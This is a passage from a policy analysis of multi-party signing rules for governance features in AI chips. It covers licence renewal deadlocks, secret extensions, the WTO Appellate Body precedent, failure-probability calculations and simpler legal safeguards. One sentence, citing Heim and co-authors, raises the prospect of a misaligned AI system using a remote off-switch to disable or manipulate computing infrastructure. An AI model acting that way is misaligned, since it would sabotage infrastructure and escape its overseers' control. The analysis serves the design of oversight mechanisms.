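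Licence length adds to this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" for AI development, but if regulators stop renewing three-month licences, some chips will run for another three months. Licences could compel an unwilling owner within ten minutes only if they lasted no more than ten minutes. Every chip would then depend on an uninterrupted broadcast, and anyone who jammed the signal for more than ten minutes could stop a data centre. The signers could issue shorter licences when a crisis seemed likely, but chips with old licences would take up to three months to switch.

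Governments can do most of the slow work in peacetime. They could agree on an emergency order, rebuild and test its firmware, and sign it with the usual five signatures. The chips would obey it only after any two of three duty officers also signed it, and it would lapse after 14 days unless five governments renewed it. The officers could act within minutes because they would only have to decide whether the emergency was real.

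Two tired officers at night are easier to deceive than five governments, and an attacker might stage an emergency to hurry them. The order should therefore have only effects that the governments would accept if the alarm were false, such as switching on daily usage reports or stopping the largest training runs while leaving hospitals' and banks' systems alone. The officers would also need independent displays, because there would be no waiting period in which someone else could notice a mistake.

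## Handling refusal and deadlock

A government may review an order, find nothing wrong with it and still refuse to sign. It may think the danger is exaggerated, distrust the other signers or want something in return. The harm from a refusal depends on what the chips do without that signature.

### Two kinds of deadlock

If an order needs signatures from five of seven governments, three can block it by refusing to sign. If the order would activate metering, their refusal leaves the feature off and data centres operate as before. The lack of oversight mainly harms the governments that wanted it. But if the chips already need a new licence every three months, and renewal also takes five signatures, the same three refusals will stop every chip within about three months.

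| Signatures needed to | If the signers can't agree | Who can hold out most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Activate metering | It stays off | Governments content without oversight |
| Renew metering that has an end date | It switches off | Governments content without oversight |
| End metering that has no end date | It stays on | Governments that want oversight |
| Renew licences or expiring firmware | The chips slow down or stop | Governments that need the chips least |

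Before activation, the other signers can reject a refuser's demands without becoming worse off. The refuser can ask for a concession worth up to what metering is worth to the other signers, but it cannot use a deadline to pressure them. The government most worried about AI has the weakest bargaining position.

Once chips need licences, whoever depends most on the chips has the weakest bargaining position. If five million chips each earn $2 an hour, a complete shutdown costs their owners $240 million a day. A country with 2% of the chips would lose $4.8 million a day, and the rest of the world about $235 million. If renewal required unanimity, that country could threaten to withhold its signature over an unrelated dispute, such as one about fishing rights, and the others would have to take the threat seriously.

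Signers can avoid the dangerous kind of deadlock by never making chips depend on renewals, but owners could then ignore their orders.

### Expiring rules and extensions

Aarne and Petrie's basic design puts the rules in firmware that expires, and every approver must sign each release. The approvers can lengthen the firmware's lifetime as it matures, or shorten it if AI starts to develop faster. If a release expires before they agree on the next one, the chips lock. For example, if the approvers are A, B and C and a release expires on 31 March, C could reject every draft of the next release until A and B paid it to sign.

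Extending the current release would keep the old rules in force while negotiations continue. The difficulty is choosing how many approvers must sign an extension.

| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals that stop the chips | Signers needed for a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

If one signature is enough, one or two approvers can't stop the chips by refusing to sign, but any approver can cheat by secretly extending the old rules for its own data centres after agreeing to stricter ones. The chips there couldn't detect that a newer release existed.

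If an extension takes two signatures, C can't cheat alone, but A and B can coerce C together. They might refuse to extend the release unless C handed over the design of its best AI model. Without an extension, A's and B's chips would also lock on 31 March. But A and B could sign an extension privately, install it only in their own data centres and leave C's chips to lock.

If an extension worked on every chip, C could restart its chips with a single leaked copy. The signers should therefore choose a format that doesn't allow extensions limited to named chips or owners. This makes the threat riskier to carry out but doesn't remove it.

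Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this kind of leverage, because a group could use it to obtain a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. But A and B would probably describe any demand in those terms.

Having more signers makes it easier to guard against both secret extensions and shutdowns caused by refusal. If any three of seven signers can extend a release, a secret extension requires three signers to collude, and a shutdown requires five to refuse.

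### Serial numbers against conflicting signatures

The signing devices that Aarne and Petrie suggest, which refuse to sign conflicting messages, could stop secret extensions by numbering or dating everything they sign. One version might work like this:

1. C signs release 13, which covers April to June. Its signing device labels the signature number 41 and records the dates.
2. C asks the device to extend release 12 until the end of June. The dates overlap, so the device refuses.
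3. If C signs the secret extension first, the device later refuses to sign release 13, and C has to explain the problem to A and B.

The device would also block some honest signatures. Suppose talks fail in March, everyone openly extends release 12 until the end of June, and the approvers reach agreement on 10 April. Their devices would not sign release 13 for any date before July. Two-week extensions would shorten the wait but require more frequent signing.

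Backup keys are a more serious problem. If C keeps a copy of its key in a second device, C can sign release 13 with one device and the extension with the other, since neither device has a record of what the other signed. Sharing a record would require the devices to communicate, and governments prefer to keep such devices offline. The approvers could instead forbid copies and replace lost keys, but this is risky if a replacement needs everyone's signature.

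C also has the device in its own building and can spend years trying to extract the key. This is a reason to combine the remedy with a rule that extensions need two signatures. Two governments would then have to conspire, and each would have to defeat its own device, to make a secret extension.

### When one state has freed its own chips

Refusal is most dangerous when the refuser's own chips no longer obey the rules. For example, A, B and C might have a million chips each, and C might find a firmware flaw that lets it remove the restrictions from all of its own. If chips need renewal signatures from all three parties to keep working, C can refuse to sign and stop the other two million. C would then have all of the working chips instead of a third. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a particular danger of limited lifetimes.

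C could hide what it has done by objecting to a privacy clause in the next release and letting the deadline pass without signing. A and B could not tell from the missing signature whether C had a sincere objection or a secret advantage.

A two-of-three extension rule would keep A's and B's chips running, but the chips would stay under the old rules if C vetoed every new release. A and B would need an emergency rule that let any two approvers suspend the restrictions. Any two approvers could then leave the agreement by falsely accusing the third of cheating, since a chip can't verify the accusation.

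This problem is much smaller for metering. Aarne and Petrie point out that when chips only verify what their owners do, a government that detects cheating can respond immediately by abandoning the limits itself. If the chips enforced the limits, it might first have to find its own way around them. But if the agreement collapses, verification alone leaves everybody with unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race.

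### The WTO Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how long a renewal that depends on consensus can stay blocked. The *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) provides for seven members on the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Three members hear each case. They serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. Governments appoint them by consensus, so a single objection can leave a seat empty.

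The United States began blocking reappointments in 2016, and by late 2019 the body had three members left. Two of the three finished their terms that December, leaving too few to hear an appeal. A procedural rule allowed departing members to finish cases they had started, but the Lowy Institute reported that one of the two was unwilling to stay on.

Seven years later, the Appellate Body's seats are still empty. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling them, and the United States refused again. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the Americans argued that the Appellate Body had created obligations nobody had agreed to, and referred back to a list of 56 examples. They did not accept that the body should operate fully while reform talks continued.

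The vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body also help governments that lose cases. The WTO can't adopt a ruling while it is under appeal, and an appeal never ends if there are no judges to hear it. Pahis explains in *Appeals After the Appellate Body* that members can therefore legally avoid adverse rulings by appealing "into the void". WTO remedies apply only to the future, so the loser pays nothing for the delay.

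In February 2026 the United States used this route itself, appealing a ruling in China's favour on American clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The country that caused the deadlock therefore gained from it, whatever the merits of its original complaint. The European Union, which wants the Appellate Body restored, had also appealed a ruling three months earlier, in a dispute with Indonesia.

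The Appellate Body case is good evidence that a large majority can't count on getting one determined refuser to give in. It is weaker evidence about chip licences, because trade continued after the Appellate Body stopped working. Three months of halted data centres would put far more pressure on everyone, including the refuser, and might lead to a settlement or a conflict much sooner. WTO members could also improvise a substitute court, whereas a chip accepts only the substitutes that its signing rule already allows.

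### Baseline rulesets

A baseline ruleset reduces the damage from a deadlock over licences by letting chips do some work without current approval. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips run anything in small clusters that have only a slow connection to the outside, as well as specific programs that the authorities have already signed as safe.

A cluster of 64 H100s, for example, would need about 12 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. During a deadlock, a hospital could keep using an approved diagnostic model, but a laboratory could not start a large training run. If the authorities approved most popular models, most chips that serve users might always operate under the baseline, and their owners would barely notice a missed renewal.

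This arrangement gives more power to chip owners and to whoever approves the permanently allowed programs, and it leaves signers less able to threaten the owners. If each government could approve its own programs, one might label a weapons model as a weather simulation. Approval should therefore require as many signatures as any other loosening of the rules.

A permanent approval cannot be withdrawn if the model turns out to be dangerous. Petrie and Aarne point out that choosing how much to allow is also difficult. If the limit is too high, the signers can control very little, and if it is too low, the baseline gives owners hardly any protection.

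The baseline also has to be stricter than the ordinary rules in every respect, or some signers will prefer a deadlock. For example, if the ordinary rules required a safety filter on a model and the baseline allowed the model without one, a government that disliked the filter could remove it by refusing to renew the rules.

### Rules that can only loosen

Voluntary updates create what Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, a system whose rules can only become more permissive. If the chips can run indefinitely, they keep running under the existing rules during a deadlock.

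Allowing rules only to be loosened gives owners a strong guarantee, but it also gives lasting influence to whoever writes the first rules. Activating a dormant feature tightens the rules, so a ratchet that applied from the day of sale would prevent activation. The ratchet could start only after activation, and might then allow metering to become less frequent but never more frequent.

Aarne and Petrie describe how a ratchet might suit stronger controls after a serious AI accident. Governments might ban all large workloads, then permit particular types as they learned which were safe. Manufacturers could first supply the restricted chips to data centres that ran only approved models, and research could move to the chips gradually after a pause.

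But every exemption would need signatures, so parties could again gain leverage by refusing to sign. If C's researchers developed a promising new kind of model, A and B could delay its exemption until C shared the model. The ratchet would protect C from new restrictions but not from old ones that had become unreasonable.

A ratchet also leaves the signers unable to respond to new problems. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a training run just under a fixed limit could do eight times as much after three years, and the signers could not lower the limit. They could not force owners to patch a flaw in the original firmware either.

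### Thresholds that fall after a delay

Another remedy is to lower the number of required signatures over time. Activation might require five of seven signatures for the first 60 days after a formal proposal and four after that. A minority of three could then delay activation for 60 days but not block it forever.

The WTO uses a similar rule to set up the panels that hear disputes before any appeal. At the November 2026 meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties, and the United States objected. If Brazil repeats the request at a later meeting, the WTO will set up the panel unless every member, including Brazil, agrees not to. This rule has let new cases proceed even though the appeal system has not worked since 2019.

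On chips, a threshold that falls over time lets a majority win by waiting. Four governments sure of winning on day 61 would have little reason to compromise on day 30. They might even cause the delay, for example by denying visas to officers who need to attend a signing ceremony. The threshold should not fall below four of seven, because two separate groups of three could then approve conflicting orders.

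The chip also needs to measure the delay. It could start counting when it receives the signed proposal, but an owner who opposed the order could withhold the proposal or switch the chip off. A published start date would avoid this if the chip had a trustworthy clock. An attacker who could set the clock forward would bring the lower threshold into effect early.

For renewals, the threshold could fall as the expiry date approaches. An extension might normally require four signatures but only two in the final week, so a stalled negotiation would be less likely to stop the chips. But two governments planning a secret extension could wait until the final week.

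### Substitutes for absent signers

Some signers fail to respond because of a war, a strike or a constitutional crisis. Each signer could name a substitute in advance, whose signature would count if the signer had been silent for 30 days. Canada might name Norway. The substitute would gain a temporary vote, and a government with many allies might gain influence over several votes.

The main technical difficulty is that a chip can't distinguish a signer's absence from a refusal, and even a signed objection might never reach it. Some other group would have to certify that a signer was absent, and it could abuse this power by declaring a dissenting government absent and calling in a more agreeable substitute.

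Limiting what substitutes can do makes the abuse less attractive. If they could only extend current rules or licences for a month, they could prevent a shutdown but not activate a new feature or remove a signer. Each government should also choose its own substitute. The choice would still need checking, because a substitute that already had a vote could end up with two, and the five approvals required by a five-of-seven rule might then reflect only four independent decisions.

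If the parties to a WTO dispute can't agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them. The Appellate Body has no such provision, so an objection can leave it empty indefinitely. A treaty on AI chips could give an official similar power to appoint signers, but that official would be an obvious target for pressure, and governments would fight hard over who got the job.

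### Outside arbitration

An arbitrator could hold a key that replaces missing signatures in a deadlock. This would give the arbitrator a casting vote, and anyone who could bribe, threaten or appoint the arbitrator would indirectly have one too. A panel of three arbitrators from different countries would be harder to control than one person. However, all the major powers would still have to trust the panel, and FlexHEG assumes that they are unlikely to find a neutral party they all trust.

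Governments could also block the appointment of arbitrators, as happened at the WTO. In April 2020 nineteen members announced a substitute appeal process, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It preserves appeals in disputes between members that have joined, but a government can stay out and still block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. To be useful in a chip treaty, arbitration would have to bind every signer from the start. The arbitrators' keys would have to be in the chips already, and the treaty would need a way to replace arbitrators that no single government could block.

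A narrow mandate would limit abuse of arbitration. When WTO members disagree about trade retaliation, the arbitrator mainly decides whether its size matches the harm done, and doesn't examine what kind of retaliation it is. A chip arbitrator could similarly be allowed to extend existing licences for up to 90 days, but not to write new rules. One side could still use repeated extensions to avoid negotiating, so the treaty could allow only two in a row.

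### The case for a veto over frontier development

The power to stop everyone's chips, treated above as a defect, is an advantage for anyone who thinks AI development should need every major stakeholder's consent. A supporter could argue that if one government wrongly blocks a training run, the others can do it next year, but they may be unable to undo a catastrophe caused by a run that went ahead.

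A government with bad motives could use the veto just as effectively as one concerned about safety. It could claim to be protecting humanity while demanding money or technology, or while training a model on chips it had secretly freed from the controls. Chips sold before the scheme began would not need the signatures, so a veto would shift power towards whoever had the most of these older chips. Delay could also do harm if the blocked research would have produced useful medicines or better defences.

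Limiting the veto to research and development, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, would make it easier to defend, but research and development is hard to separate from deployment, because a chip that serves a model to customers can also generate training data for the next one. If a veto expired after six months and the other parties could then proceed with a supermajority, it would still give much of the protection against haste and leave less room for blackmail. It would not satisfy anyone who thinks some systems should never be built without universal consent.

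### Leaving the treaty

A government that withdraws from a treaty keeps its private key, and its signature remains valid on the chips. It could therefore keep voting on rules it no longer accepts. If it stops signing, the effect is the same as a permanent refusal, which may be tolerable in a scheme that requires five of seven signatures but blocks every decision in one that requires unanimity.

Members could prepare for a possible withdrawal when they join. Each could sign an amendment that removes its own key and deposit it with the other members, for use six months after the signer gives notice of withdrawal. The chips would need a rule for accepting such amendments. Whoever held the deposited files would gain the power to expel members, but requiring a majority of the remaining members to countersign would reduce that danger. A withdrawing state might reasonably object if its own data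 centres still needed licences from the group it had left, so the treaty should specify in advance whether the chips in those data centres fall back to the baseline, run freely or stop.

Enforced rules make a sudden exit difficult. A state can't rewrite them alone, so unless it finds a way to break them, it has to build new chips without the controls. Aarne and Petrie think this would give the others time to react. They add that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that governments could deliberately keep it that way.

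Temporary commitments can also provide a warning. Petrie and colleagues suggest that participants renew their commitments before the old ones expire. If one-year commitments come up for renewal after nine months, the other governments have three months to respond if one declines.

Whether leaving is tempting depends on what a state expects to gain. Aarne and Petrie model a race between two powers. They set the value of staying in the agreement at 1 and the value of winning the race at *W*. If *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins, staying is better when

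*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 10%, the agreement holds if *p* is below 74%. The model treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe, which probably makes agreements look too stable. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the limit on *p* would fall to about 68%.

These values are guesses, but the model shows why the renewal rule matters. A state that can stop its rival's chips when leaving the agreement has a much better chance of winning, so giving each signer that power could make the agreement less stable.

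### When a signer disappears

A signer can also cease to exist. A company may go bankrupt, a regulator may merge with another agency, or a state may break up. This can affect the signing rule in the same way as a lost key, but the key may also survive and come under someone else's control. After a coup, the chips would accept signatures from whichever faction held the key, even if every other government recognised its rival.

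The treaty needs a rule for who inherits a key, which is fairly easy to settle for a company with a legal successor but very hard for a country in civil war. In doubtful cases, the signers could freeze the key for a year while they decide who should inherit it. If orders need five of the seven keys, the other six holders could still approve them. But freezing a key gives power to those who judge whether a government has collapsed, and they might decide too quickly that a government they dislike has done so.

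Permanently removing a vanished signer calls for more caution. One approach would let six of seven signers propose the removal after the seventh had missed two yearly test signatures, then require them to sign again a year later. If the missing government reappeared in the meantime, the others could refuse the second signature. Six dishonest signers could still expel the seventh, but they would have to do so in public and keep agreeing for a year. A scheme that requires every signer's consent to any change would not allow even this kind of removal, so the disappearance of one signer would freeze the rules for the life of the chips.

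## Comparing signing rules with numbers

A signing rule can fail by letting the wrong people activate a feature or by preventing the right people from activating it. Designers of nuclear command systems face the same problem. *Who controls the off switch?*, a 2010 paper on smart electricity meters by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, notes that if one presidential aide carries the only launch codes, an attack on the leadership could leave the arsenal intact but useless. A simple calculation shows how much each signing rule reduces one risk and increases the other.

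### Seven signers and two risks

This comparison covers a manufacturer, a regulator and five treaty members over five years. Each has an assumed 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that someone else gains control of its signature through theft, deception or coercion. Each also has an assumed 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a justified order. Nobody has measured these figures, and they serve only to compare the rules. For now, the signers' outcomes are assumed to be independent of one another.

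Call the two chances *p* and *q*, and let C(*n*, *i*) be the number of ways to choose *i* signers from *n*. Under k of n, wrongful activation requires at least *k* compromised signers, so its probability is

*W* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to *n*.

A justified order fails if the signers who don't sign make up a blocking group, which has the probability

*F* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*.

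If any four of the seven signers can activate the feature, the largest term in *W* is 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³, or 0.0188%. Adding the cases with five, six or seven compromised signers brings *W* to 0.0194%. A justified order fails when at least four signers don't sign, which has a probability of 0.27%.

For compound rules, the probabilities of the parts multiply. The chance that at least three of the five treaty members are compromised is 0.116%. If the rule also requires both the manufacturer and the regulator, the chance of wrongful activation is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.00116, or 0.00029%. The probability that enough signers are available is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.991, so a justified order fails 19.7% of the time. If the rule requires only one of the manufacturer and the regulator, 1 − 0.95² replaces 0.05 × 0.05 in the calculation for wrongful activation, and 1 − 0.1² replaces 0.9 × 0.9 in the calculation for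 availability.

| Who must sign | Wrongful activation | Justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any 4 of 7 | 0.019% | 0.27% |
| Any 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| Manufacturer or regulator, plus 3 of 5 members | 0.011% | 1.8% |
| Manufacturer and regulator, plus 3 of 5 members | 0.00029% | 19.7% |
| All seven | 0.00000008% | 52% |

Requiring four of seven signatures makes both wrongful activation and the failure of a justified order less likely than relying on the manufacturer alone, because four fairly reliable signers rarely fail at once. Raising the threshold above four further reduces the risk of wrongful activation but makes a justified order more likely to fail. If all seven had to sign, a justified order would fail more often than it succeeded.

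Choosing between the stricter rules requires a judgement about harm. Suppose there is a chance *g* that a justified order will be needed at all, and that a wrongful activation is *h* times as bad as failing to carry out a justified one. The stricter of two rules is then worth having if

*h* > *g* × (increase in *F*) / (decrease in *W*).

Moving from four signatures to five raises *F* by 2.3 percentage points and lowers *W* by 0.0188 points, so the fifth signature is worthwhile only if *h* exceeds 122*g*. If *g* is 20%, a wrongful activation would have to be about 24 times as bad as a missed one, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is.

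The compound rule that requires both the manufacturer and the regulator is much harder to justify. It also takes five signatures, but compared with any five of seven, it roughly halves an already tiny risk of wrongful activation and makes a missed activation nearly eight times as likely. With the same *g*, a wrongful activation would have to be about 11,000 times as bad as a missed one to justify the compound rule. Giving the manufacturer and the regulator separate vetoes therefore needs another justification, such as technical knowledge or legal authority.

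### What research on cryptocurrency keys adds

*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) generalizes this calculation. Each key is safe, lost, leaked (both the owner and an attacker have it) or stolen (only the attacker has it). With *n* keys there are 4ⁿ combinations, and a computer adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the owner can satisfy the rule and the attacker can't. *A Taxonomy of Access Control* (Schneier, 2022) points out that the idea applies well beyond cryptocurrency. Eyal combines both kinds of failure into one number because the owner loses the money either way. For dormant features, it makes more sense to keep the two kinds of failure separate because they harm different people.

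Eyal finds that requiring any two of three keys is best in many realistic settings. But with four identical keys, small risks and some chance of theft, the best rule, surprisingly, often gives one key two votes and the others one each, and requires three votes. If theft is the only risk, adding a fourth key to three, or an eighth to seven, doesn't help. A government under hostile control is like a stolen key, since it would sign wrongful orders and refuse justified ones. A treaty designed mainly to guard against such captures would therefore gain little from an eighth signer.

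Adding unreliable signers can sometimes reduce the risk of failure. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) considers keys that each have a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leaking. It finds that adding two keys with a 30% chance of leaking, but no chance of loss, cuts the risk of failure about tenfold.

Suppose the seven-signer example required an auditor's signature in addition to four of the seven. If the auditor had a 30% chance of being compromised but never refused a legitimate order, the chance of wrongful activation would fall from 0.019% to 0.006%, and the failure rate would stay at 0.27%. But if the auditor had a 10% chance of not signing a legitimate order, the failure rate would rise to 10.2%. A public register that automatically signs a receipt for every published order would come closer than a human auditor to never refusing a legitimate order.

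### When signers fail together

These small percentages depend heavily on the signers failing independently. Suppose several signers pay the same company to look after their keys, and that company has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unavailable. The results under a four-of-seven rule are as follows.

| Keys held by one custodian | Wrongful activation | Justified order fails |
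|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 3 | 0.93% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 5% | 10% |

If one custodian holds two of the keys, the rule does exactly as well as three of five independent signers. If the custodian holds four, the rule does no better than a single key, because the custodian can satisfy it alone and nobody can satisfy it without the custodian. Ronin's five-of-nine rule failed in much the same way.

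Shared political control has similar effects. If the US government can direct the manufacturer, the regulator and one treaty member, then the five-of-seven rule and both compound rules all require the United States plus any two of the other four members. With the same 5% and 10% for each independent decision-maker, the probability of wrongful activation is 0.07% and the probability of failure is 10.3% under all three rules.

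Engineers have dealt with shared causes of failure for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded from operating experience and risk studies that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, because one cause can defeat several backups. The simplest way to include these failures in a calculation is the beta-factor model. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, the model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat write that it became the de facto standard because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

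If a fraction β of each signer's risk comes from causes that affect everyone, such as a flaw in signing software that all seven use, the chance of wrongful activation is approximately

β*p* + *W*((1 − β)*p*),

where the second term is the earlier formula with a slightly smaller *p*. With β at 10%, the first term alone is 0.5%. No threshold can bring the total below that. Four of seven then has a 0.51% chance of wrongful activation, about 26 times the figure for independent signers, and requiring all seven signatures would reduce it by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Halving β would reduce it by a quarter of a point. Money spent on separate software, suppliers and buildings would therefore do far more good than a higher threshold.

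### Which rankings survive

The next table shows results under different assumptions. In each cell, the first figure is the chance of wrongful activation and the second is the chance that a justified order fails.

| Who must sign | Both chances doubled | 30% chance of not signing | 10% of risk from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer alone | 10% / 20% | 5% / 30% | 5% / 10% |
| Any 4 of 7 | 0.27% / 3.3% | 0.019% / 13% | 0.51% / 1.2% |
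| Any 5 of 7 | 0.018% / 15% | 0.0006% / 35% | 0.50% / 2.9% |
| Manufacturer or regulator, plus 3 of 5 | 0.16% / 9.6% | 0.011% / 24% | 0.51% / 2.4% |
| Manufacturer and regulator, plus 3 of 5 | 0.0086% / 40% | 0.00029% / 59% | 0.50% / 19% |
| All seven | 0.00001% / 79% | 0.00000008% / 92% | 0.50% / 49% |

Some rules can be ranked without knowing the probabilities. Any group that satisfies the rule requiring the manufacturer, the regulator and three members also satisfies five of seven, and any group that satisfies five of seven also satisfies four of seven. A stricter rule in this series therefore never has a higher chance of wrongful activation or a lower chance of failure than a looser one, even if the signers' failures are correlated. This assumes only that the signers behave the same way under both rules.

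Comparisons with a single key are less robust. A five-of-seven rule becomes less reliable than the manufacturer alone when each signer has more than about a 26% chance of not signing. A four-of-seven rule remains more reliable as long as that chance is below half and the signers are independent. It loses this advantage if one custodian holds four of the keys.

The compound rule's poor reliability also depends on how often the two signers with vetoes fail to sign. If the manufacturer and the regulator each had only a 1% chance of not signing, a justified order would fail 2.8% of the time instead of 19.7%. A 1% chance might be realistic for a manufacturer with a legal duty to sign, but that duty would make its signature less independent.

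### Why refusals are hard to estimate

The 10% chance of not signing combines equipment failure with political refusal. Engineers can estimate the failure rate by testing a thousand identical signing devices, but this method doesn't work for refusal because there are only a few governments, they have never voted on an activation order, and each order will differ from the last. Even for ordinary cryptocurrency keys, Eyal calls user studies of how often keys fail "critically missing".

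Refusals are also correlated because the signers react to the same evidence. Suppose nine orders in ten have strong evidence behind them, and each signer has a 5% chance of refusing one. The tenth is controversial, and each signer has a 55% chance of refusing it. The average chance of refusal is still 10%, but the chance that an order needing four of seven signatures fails rises from 0.27% to 6.1%. Nearly all the failures involve controversial orders, which may well include the most important ones.

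Unlike a device failure, a government's refusal may depend partly on the signing rule, because unanimity rewards holding out for a concession. If unanimity raised each signer's chance of refusing from 10% to 20%, orders would fail 79% of the time rather than 52%. The calculation for independent signers therefore probably makes unanimity look better than it is.

Past behaviour may also be a poor guide. The United States has refused more than a hundred times to fill the WTO's Appellate Body, but these refusals all follow from one policy, which a new administration could reverse in a day. Assessors would learn more from exercises where officials respond to several realistic draft orders, although a government may behave differently when the order is real.

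### Simpler safeguards

A four-of-seven scheme with one backup device for each signer needs at least 14 hardware security modules, seven teams of officers and seven legal procedures. Designers should first ask whether something simpler would meet the same need.

One option is a single key that its holder may legally use only with permission from a court or a vote of the legislature. Anderson and Fuloria similarly suggest that a bank could keep the backup key for smart meters in its vault and release it only after the energy regulator had applied to a court. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends other legal safeguards for controls on computing, including public consultation, protection for whistleblowers, inspectors general and judicial review.

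These measures suit a national scheme well. A judge can hear the chip's owner and give reasons, which no signature check can do. If the manufacturer had a 5% chance of being compromised and the court would stop nine wrongful orders in ten, the chance of wrongful activation would be 0.5%. That is about the same as for a four-of-seven signing rule when common causes account for 10% of the compromise risk. But the court has to control physical access to the key. If the key stays on the manufacturer's signing server, a thief can use it without the court's approval. Foreign buyers also gain little from a safeguard that another country's legislature can repeal.

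A single key with public logging is even cheaper. Before activating a feature, the chip would require a receipt from a public register and a waiting period, as it might under a multi-party scheme. Anderson and Fuloria propose a delay of about 14 days before a meter moves a customer to prepayment, so that an attack through this function would be obvious before it took effect. Logging doesn't make theft of the key less likely, but it prevents secret activation. Someone other than the key holder must be able to cancel orders, since a thief with the only key could otherwise keep sending new ones. This may be enough for metering, which does limited harm if someone wrongly activates it for a few days.

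The lightest option is voluntary attestation by owners. Aarne and Petrie stress that owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an unlawful demand. No one could activate anything against an owner's wishes, so there would be no activation key to steal. As with voluntary updates, an owner with something to hide would decline, though if one government refused another's request, the refusal would at least be a visible warning.

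Whichever rule they choose, designers can also limit what a single order can do. Anderson and Fuloria suggest that a regulator could keep its key in equipment that allows only a few thousand meters a day to change hands. A chip scheme could require a separate order for each batch of chips and accept orders for at most one batch a week. This limit would delay a justified emergency order as much as an attack.

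Their most radical suggestion is to avoid using the off-switch. When electricity runs short, a utility could charge customers on interruptible tariffs ten times as much for two hours instead of cutting them off. This would remove most of the opportunity for abuse. The equivalent for chips would be to build in metering but no means of disabling them, and to enforce limits through fines or trade measures. These penalties work better on companies than on governments.

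Shared signatures are most useful when the parties don't trust any one country's courts, the feature could do serious harm, and owners can't be relied on to volunteer. If any of these conditions is missing, a simpler safeguard may be enough.

### Heim's reservations and the strongest reply

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* sets out several objections that apply to governance features in chips no matter who signs for them. Hackers or a misaligned AI system could use a remote off-switch to disable or manipulate computing infrastructure. Companies might capture the regulator, and governments might use central control over computing to suppress dissent.

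Controls on computing also become less effective over time. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and developers may learn to spread training across many small data centres. Specialised models can be dangerous without much computation. Heim and his co-authors give the example of AlphaFold 2, which needed comparatively little training to outperform people at predicting protein structures. Tight controls may also push countries to develop chips without them. The paper concludes that remote enforcement may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

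Shared signatures help with abuse of power but do nothing about better algorithms or uncontrolled chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, offers the strongest reply because it accepts many of these difficulties. It assumes that scattered data centres can train large models with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even those uses. It still concludes that states could verify rules for AI development and deployment in data centres, but only after a few years of serious effort. One of its schemes would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and use a jointly checked facility to run confidential computations.

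Others emphasise that the basic technology is familiar and useful. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that iPhones already use hardware mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres (CNAS, 2024). IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that developers could use such mechanisms to prove that a model had passed safety tests without exposing sensitive information, which would widen access to AI while preserving security.

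The commercial examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Google is checking its own chips and Apple doesn't have to protect an iPhone against a government with a laboratory and several years. Harack and colleagues make a better case, but mainly for metering and attestation, which provide evidence. Their findings do little to address Heim's concern that someone could misuse a mechanism that disables chips. Their scheme also weakens one argument for dormant features, because if states can install verification hardware in data centres later, they have less need to build it into every chip in advance.

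### What an assessor should demand

Anderson and Fuloria wanted regulators to require a safety case from anyone selling smart meters with a remote off-switch. This is a documented argument that analyses every way an attacker could interrupt the supply and explains how the system would resist and recover. They also recommended publishing the design and the test plan, so that as many people as possible could look for mistakes. An assessor of a signing scheme should expect the same, with evidence on these points:

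- Every way to activate the feature, including firmware updates, debug access and recovery keys. If the signing rule has a 0.019% chance of wrongful activation but the manufacturer's firmware key can also activate the feature and has a 5% chance of being compromised, the combined chance is 5.02%.
- Who can influence each signer, whether through legal orders, hosting or shared suppliers. The sponsors should repeat the calculations with connected signers counted as one.
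- Results for a range of assumptions, including some in which the signers fail together. A scheme that looks safe only if everyone is independent should not pass.
- An attack by a hostile team that has the chips, the full design and months to work. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering by state-level attackers as an open problem, along with protecting owners' secrets and adapting the mechanisms to different types of computer cluster.
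- A complete rehearsal on production chips, with a recent test signature from every signer and a record of how long each stage took, from the first draft of the order to the first verified meter reading.
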